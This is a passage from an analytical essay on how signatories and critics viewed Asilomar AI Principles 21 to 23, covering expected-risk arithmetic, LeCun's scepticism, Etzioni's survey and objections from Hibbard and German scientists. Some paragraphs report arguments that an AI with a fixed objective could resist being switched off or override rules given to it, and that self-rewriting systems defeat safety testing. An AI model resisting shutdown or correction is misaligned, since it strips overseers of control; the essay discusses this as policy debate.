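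10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million lives.

Both calculations use the same probability and the same disaster. One result is over a million times larger because it rests on the moral judgement that people who do not yet exist count as much as people alive now. Principle 21 gives no guidance on this judgement. Two signatories could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the risk deserves a small committee or a large part of the world's research budget.

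If 10<sup>16</sup> future people are included, the probability would have to fall to 7.5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> before the expected loss returned to 75. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, so the huge number of possible victims determines the answer almost regardless of what researchers discover. Lin presumably meant this when he said that such numbers "break the formula every time".

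One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But then a planner could dismiss a serious risk by dividing it into pieces. A one-in-a-thousand danger could consist of 10,000 separate scenarios, each with a probability of one in ten million, all below the threshold.

Expected impact is a better guide when the probabilities come from experience, as they do for road accidents. Lin's objection is also weak against people who consider the danger substantial, because by their estimates the expected toll is enormous even without counting future generations.

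Yampolskiy used the multiplication that Lin warned about and endorsed the result, saying that even a small probability of existential risk becomes very significant "once multiplied by all the people it will impact". Selman also argued from a small probability, but he wanted only part of the research community to work on the problem. Yampolskiy expected people to lose control of superintelligent systems, so the argument from tiny probabilities was mainly useful for persuading people who were more optimistic than he was.

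In her comment on Principle 21, Dragan named an immediate risk, that AI agents would behave in unwanted and surprising ways because people specify objectives badly. Researchers could already observe this in robotics, so they could study it without agreeing on the probability of extinction. But she did not multiply probability by harm, and her answer does not help anyone decide how much to spend on more extreme versions of the problem.

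Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit outside the universities. In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), he argued that attention should instead be proportional to how much good it is likely to do. Suppose one risk has an expected toll of 100 deaths and another of 10, and a given sum of money would reduce the first by 1% and the second by half. The money would prevent one death if spent on the larger risk and five if spent on the smaller, but Principle 21 would direct more effort to the larger. Soares's rule is better for setting a budget, but it does not solve Lin's problem, because the planner must still decide whether to include future people.

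### Principles 22 and 23: self-improvement and the common good

Signatories' opinions on Principles 22 and 23 are the least well documented. Fourteen of the interviews that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) conducted in 2017 contain no discussion of Principle 22, which calls for strict controls on self-improving AI. FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, an index of articles on individual principles, lists no articles on Principle 22 or 23, but the index is incomplete, since it omits the article on Principle 19.

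Two remarks bear indirectly on Principle 22. Weld said that "maybe someday in the distant future" AI systems would be able to build other AI systems, which suggests that he did not consider the matter urgent. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, said in a discussion of Principle 6, on safety, that a superintelligent machine could constantly rewrite its own code, and that she did not know how anyone would verify that it was trustworthy (*Susan Schneider Interview*, Conn, 2017). This is a serious problem for Principle 22, because a safety test of one version of a program might reveal little about the next.

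Principle 23, under which superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals", received more comment, but only Lin, of the six interviewed signatories in the table, discussed it. He called it perhaps the most ambitious of the principles. He said the problem was that people would have to find a common set of values or decide whose to follow, and everyone would recommend their own.

Conn also asked three academics about Principle 23, but not whether or why they had signed. Schneider thought that widely shared ideals would have to be fairly thin. Even a rule against harming people is open to dispute, because a utilitarian might sacrifice one person for the greater good and a follower of Kant would refuse, at least without that person's consent. Susan Craw, a research professor at Robert Gordon University in Scotland, was concerned about enforcement. In the Future of Life Institute's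 *Susan Craw Interview*, she compared a rogue state developing superintelligence to one developing nuclear weapons, and hoped that well-behaved countries would keep up because there were more of them and they could share their work.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, thought the principle was valuable mainly because of its timing. He borrowed the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who defined a fair arrangement as one that people would choose without knowing what position they would occupy. In 2017 nobody knew which country or company would develop the most powerful AI, so people could agree that it should benefit everyone before anybody had "a very strong, selfish interest" in breaking the agreement, as Greene put it in *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017).

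This is probably the best argument for publishing such a vague principle so early, but it does not explain why the winner would keep the agreement once it was clear who had won. Lin was doubtful about this. He considered norms much better than nothing, but warned that if they were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

### The sceptics: Jordan and LeCun

Some signatories were sceptical about AI risk or about AI itself. Four months before Asilomar, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the report of a Stanford-based study panel chaired by Peter Stone, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. None of the Principles describes the threat as imminent, so Stone could sign them without contradicting that finding.

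In his April 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Michael Jordan argued that researchers were still very far from imitating human intelligence and that excitement and fear about it drew attention away from systems already making important decisions. He described a prenatal scan at which a geneticist pointed to white spots around his unborn child's heart and put the chance of Down syndrome at one in 20. Jordan found that the underlying statistics came from an older, lower-resolution machine and concluded that the spots were probably just noise that the newer machine could detect. He reasoned that many other parents must have received the same misleading advice because people had used data in the wrong setting, with no intelligent machine involved.

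In a July 2025 paper, *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan criticised the habit of measuring AI against an individual human mind. He argued that much of human intelligence is social, so engineers should use economics to help design systems of people and machines. This doesn't conflict with Principle 19, because someone can believe human-level AI is far away without believing it is impossible. Jordan's views would fit less comfortably with Principle 21, which emphasises catastrophic and existential risks, because he was at least as worried about mundane errors repeated across millions of people.

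LeCun is the clearest case. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names him as a signatory sceptical of existential risk. He spoke at Asilomar about extending deep learning to complete agents. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They wrote that humans acquired that drive through evolution, which machines have not undergone. Russell replied in a Facebook discussion that a machine with a fixed objective could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. LeCun thought this would happen only if designers clever enough to build superintelligence were foolish enough to give it a bad objective and no safeguards.

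That exchange contains the main disagreement. LeCun expected engineers to notice and correct bad objectives along the way, as they do with other machines. Russell and Dragan feared that a sufficiently capable system might prevent engineers from correcting its objectives.

LeCun remained skeptical of the risk. He declined to sign the 2023 call for a pause, saying he disagreed with its premise, and in October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." In August 2025 he proposed building AI with fixed objectives that it could not override, including empathy and submission to humans. That November, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a largely automated cyberattack, he accused people of using "dubious studies" to get open-source AI regulated out of existence. He was then leaving Meta (formerly Facebook) to found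 a company that would build AI with an internal model of the physical world. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were a dead end for reaching superintelligence.

This last claim is a strong assumption about the limits of one method. Principle 19 concerns AI as a whole, and LeCun has repeatedly said that machines will eventually surpass people, so he has not broken it. Principle 21 is harder to reconcile with his remarks because, as Lin's example shows, a risk with a very low probability can still have a large expected impact. To argue that existential risk needs little attention because it is so unlikely, LeCun would have to count only people alive today, treat the probability as practically zero or reject that kind of calculation. His proposed safeguards are at least a plan for mitigation, which the principle requires.

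He supports open-source AI and has argued that open models prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. This is close to the requirement in Principle 23 that superintelligence benefit everyone. But his position fits badly with Principle 22, which requires strict control of systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. A developer that released such a system for anyone to download and modify would have no reliable way to enforce those controls.

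## Prominent academics who are missing from the list or disagreed

LeCun signed the Principles while dismissing existential risk, so signing did not require much worry about superintelligence. A missing name is just as hard to interpret. Some prominent researchers attended the conference but are not on the 2018 list. Others, including Geoffrey Hinton, are on neither the attendance record nor the list. A few academics publicly objected to the Principles, and some of them wanted stricter rules for advanced AI.

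### Attendees who are not on the 2018 list

At least ten prominent researchers who, according to Conn's record, took part in the events at Asilomar are not on the 2018 list. Four of them are listed as signatories of FLI's 2015 letter on research priorities.

| Attendee | Post in January 2017 | Part in the conference or workshop | Listed under the 2015 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Dietterich | Professor, Oregon State University | Talk on control and uncertainty; panel on human-level AI | Yes |
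| Manuela Veloso | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Talk in the same session as Dietterich; same panel | No |
| Tom Mitchell | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | In the group photograph | Yes |
| Moshe Vardi | Professor, Rice University | Talk on governance and ethics; panel on automation | Yes |
| Richard Sutton | Professor, University of Alberta, Canada | In the group photograph | No |
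| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Scientific director, Swiss AI Lab IDSIA | Short talk; two panels on human-level AI | No |
| Daniela Rus | Professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Talk on economics; panel on automation | No |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | Professor, Arizona State University; president of AAAI | Panel on policy and governance | No |
| Oren Etzioni | Chief executive, Allen Institute for AI | Panel on human-level AI | Yes |
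| Andrew Ng | Chief scientist, Baidu; adjunct professor, Stanford University | Panel on automation | No |

Any of the ten may have signed the Principles without appearing on the 2018 list, and the displayed signatories of the 2015 letter are also only a selection. Only FLI's complete list or the person's own account could confirm whether someone signed the Principles. Those who did not sign may have disliked one principle, disliked open letters or never got round to it.

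Participation in the conference is weak evidence of whether someone agreed with the principles. Etzioni and Schmidhuber sat on the Saturday panel about human-level AI with Bengio, LeCun and Dragan, who all signed. The ten could also vote on the draft as attendees, but a principle needed only 90% approval, so it could have passed even if all ten rejected it.

The attendance record also has gaps. The programme lists Kambhampati as a panellist, but he is not named in the group photograph's caption or among the people who missed the photograph. The caption also identifies one person only by a question mark. Someone missing from the record was therefore probably absent, but may have attended.

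### Geoffrey Hinton and the 2015 letter

Hinton, whose neural network research helped create deep learning, worked at the University of Toronto and Google. He is not in the attendance record or on the 2018 list, but he had signed FLI's 2015 letter. Blue and Hogan mention that he also backed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the Principles, but he had already voiced concern about AI. In a *New Yorker* article of November 2015, he said that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but that he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. His earlier forecast might have made signing seem less urgent, though that is a guess.

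His signature on the 2015 letter also doesn't show that he would have accepted the long-term principles. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by the day of its announcement, but they agreed to rather little. The firmest sentence in the Future of Life Institute's text is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which a researcher who cared only about reliable self-driving cars could accept.

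The letter has faint counterparts to three of the long-term principles. Its signatories said that "we cannot predict what we might achieve" with the help of AI, which resembles the open-mindedness of Principle 19, but they meant benefits such as the eradication of disease and poverty. They expected AI's effect on society to grow, whereas Principle 20 raises the possibility of a profound change in the history of life on Earth. Principle 21 refers to catastrophic and existential risks, while the letter mentions only "potential pitfalls".

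Principles 22 and 23 have no counterpart in the letter, which contains no rules about what developers may build, how strictly they must control it or whom it should benefit. The attached research agenda discussed a possible intelligence explosion, but as a question to study. Someone could support that research without accepting that self-improving systems "must" be under strict controls.

This difference also applies to Dietterich and Etzioni. Their 2015 signatures show that they wanted safety research, but don't show what they thought of the five principles that FLI published two years later. By late 2026 the letter had 11,251 signatures, about twice as many as the Principles. The letter's milder wording may have helped, but so may the two extra years and the publicity from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signing it.

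### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni made his doubts about superintelligence public in an article for *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, four months before Asilomar. He criticised news coverage of the long-term risks of AI and blamed much of it on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He complained that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and offered his own survey.

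Etzioni had asked 193 AAAI fellows, senior researchers honoured for their work, when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". He used Bostrom's definition, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, which collects forecasts about AI.

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
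|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The stronger claim in the headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

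Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the book was influential because it explained why superintelligent AI might have terrible consequences and why people should start work on the problem well in advance, and that Etzioni had missed this. Their argument does not require superintelligence to be close. Both men went to Asilomar and signed the Principles.

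They were right about the main point. Etzioni asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. If astronomers discovered an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 40 years, they would all answer "in more than 25 years" when asked when it would hit, and none would mean that the asteroid was harmless.

The survey also gave fellows no way to express uncertainty. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and one who saw a 1% chance would both sensibly have chosen "in more than 25 years", because each thought that outcome was likelier. But under Principle 21, which ties effort to expected impact, they should support very different amounts of preparation.

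The 113 fellows who did not reply add further doubt. The share of all 193 fellows who expected superintelligence within 25 years could be anywhere from 3% (6 fellows), if none of the 113 expected it, to 62% (119 fellows), if all of them did. The true figure was surely much closer to 3%, and the survey is decent evidence that few eminent AI researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was near. Etzioni was entitled to cite it against newspapers that implied otherwise.

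The survey has limited bearing on the Principles. The 60 fellows who gave a date, however distant, could have signed all five long-term principles without contradicting their answer. The 20 who answered "never" would have had trouble accepting Principle 19, the warning against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI capabilities, unless they meant that people would choose not to build superintelligence. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check which of the 80 later signed.

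The survey's ten-year period ended in 2026. AI had not by then surpassed the best people in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills, so the respondents were right to reject the earliest date. The second period, 10–25 years, lasts until 2041. AI has advanced much faster since 2016 than most researchers expected, and the six fellows who chose this period no longer look like outliers. The majority could still be right, but few people would now call 2041 beyond the foreseeable horizon.

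Several other well-known academics criticised the fear of superintelligence in general. Their remarks are easily mistaken for criticism of the Principles but did not target them. Pedro Domingos, a professor at the University of Washington, sided with Mark Zuckerberg against Musk in their public quarrel over AI in July 2017. *the fearless side of the great debate* (2017), a blog post on AI ethics, describes him as sceptical of all superintelligence fears and "even of AI ethics in general". Ng said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, attacked predictions about powerful AI in a widely read essay in October 2017.

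### Objections to the Principles themselves

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, refused to sign and explained why in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), which appeared within days of the principles. He had signed the 2015 letter and attended the Puerto Rico conference, but FLI had not invited him to Asilomar. He thought Principles 19 and 20 were correct, though he took them to describe AI's "unlimited potential", which is stronger than their actual wording.

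Hibbard objected that the public would have no way of knowing what advanced AI was doing. Principles 7 and 8 require explanations when AI causes harm or takes part in judicial decisions, but he expected many actions of advanced systems to be too complex and subtle for people to notice. He imagined children learning to talk by talking with machines owned by companies that sold political influence. He thought people could protect themselves only if developers disclosed the purpose and means of every advanced system, and he did not sign because the principles omitted this requirement.

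He also thought that the vague wording made secrecy more dangerous. People have conflicting interests and disagree about what a healthy society is, so somebody has to decide what "human values" in Principle 10 or the health of society in Principle 17 means in practice. Without transparency, a technology elite would decide, and the public would have to trust them. Even the promise of shared prosperity could mean subsistence payments for people who lost their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI.

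Hibbard anticipated the objection that disclosure would help criminals build dangerous systems. He argued that data is a bigger obstacle than algorithms, and that governments could find secret AI projects by their heavy use of processors and electricity, much as they look for nuclear weapons programmes. His argument is plausible for a project that trains a large system from scratch. It is weaker for someone who steals or downloads a trained system, because they don't need to gather the data again and need far less computing power.

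Disclosure may also explain less than he hoped, because the public might learn what a system is for and still not know why it did something. Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the behaviour of complex AI cannot always be reconstructed from its algorithms, as AlphaGo had already shown.

Their paper is the most thorough criticism of the long-term principles. The eight authors, four of them professors, wrote it for the Federation of German Scientists, which traces its origins to a 1957 protest by 18 physicists against nuclear armament. They called the Principles "an excellent starting point" for discussion and agreed that researchers would probably create strong AI, by which they meant AI with a general ability to learn and develop autonomously. But they thought the Principles were far too permissive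 and wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a possible grave danger before anyone can prove it.

Bartosch and colleagues argue that Principle 19 draws the wrong conclusion from the lack of consensus. If nobody knows when strong AI will arrive or what it will do, they say, states should agree on red lines in advance and enforce them. This criticism confuses limits on what AI will be able to do, the subject of Principle 19, with red lines, which limit what people may build. Someone who assumes no upper limit to AI's abilities has, if anything, more reason to want red lines. The objection applies better to the whole document, which contains no red lines for superintelligence.

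The German team's complaint about Principle 20 is harder to answer. They objected that FLI asked people to plan for a profound change in the history of life without asking whether anyone has the right to bring about a change whose direction and extent nobody can foresee. They thought FLI was assuming that people will build whatever they can. They listed technologies that some societies had given up, including biological and chemical weapons and CFC coolants. They admitted that societies usually did this only after the harm had occurred, and that other countries sometimes took advantage of their restraint.

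Principle 21 requires "efforts", which can fail. Bartosch and colleagues argue that any catastrophic risk that is more than negligible should immediately trigger every measure needed to avert it. Their rule doesn't require multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of victims, a calculation that troubled Patrick Lin, but someone still has to decide which risks are negligible.

They thought the wording of Principle 22 suited the danger, except that it leaves out the option of banning strong AI. They conceded that someone might ignore a ban to gain power. The safeguard they recommended, programming ethical principles irrevocably into every AI system, has a similar weakness. Earlier in the paper, they asked who could guarantee that a strong AI would not override the rules people gave it.

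Their sharpest question about Principle 23 was why people should want to allow superintelligence at all. They also doubted that "widely shared ethical ideals" could guide anyone. Being rich is a widely shared ideal, and so is the literal application of religious law in parts of the world. By their estimate, more than a billion people support a woman's right to choose an abortion and more than a billion support protecting life from conception, so a developer could satisfy the principle's wording by serving either ideal.

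Finally, they objected to the 90% rule because it let a few people block a restriction, and the technology would then go ahead without it. The team proposed instead that developing or using a risky technology should require 90% approval, so that a small minority could stop it. They did not say who should vote. The same minority could also block a medical system that would save many lives, and the precautionary principle gives little help in weighing that loss.

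Other critics cared more about who had written the Principles. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) welcomed the aims as "good stuff" in their *Guardian* article, *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, but found them "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", meaning that hardly anyone could object to them. Both wanted a wider public debate. Conn's record includes an Andrew Maynard, presumably the same person, so one of the first public critics had probably attended the meeting.

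Anthony Aguirre of FLI had told Gizmodo that the organisers hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" while relying on the expert knowledge of AI developers. Blue and Hogan saw this reliance as the problem. They recalled that Paul Berg, the biochemist who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, had warned that scientists should settle rules with the public before corporate researchers dominate a field. By 2017 large companies already employed many leading AI researchers, including three of the seven members of FLI's scientific committee.

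Blue and Hogan also said that prominent critics of AI's social effects, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker, were missing from both the conference and the signatories. They were wrong about Whittaker's attendance, since Conn names her in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, who had argued in 2016 that fears of superintelligence distracted people from sexism and racism in existing systems, spoke on the Sunday panel about AI and law. Whittaker's and Crawford's attendance shows that FLI had not shut out this kind of criticism entirely, though it does not show that either woman accepted the Principles.

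Blue and Hogan also argue that FLI drew attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that researchers had already documented, such as discrimination, surveillance and environmental damage. This exaggerates the conference's focus, because only one of the five half-day sessions was about superintelligence, although another dealt with human-level AI. The criticism is fairer to the Principles themselves, since none of them mentions racial or sexual discrimination or the environment, whereas Principle 21 explicitly mentions existential risk.
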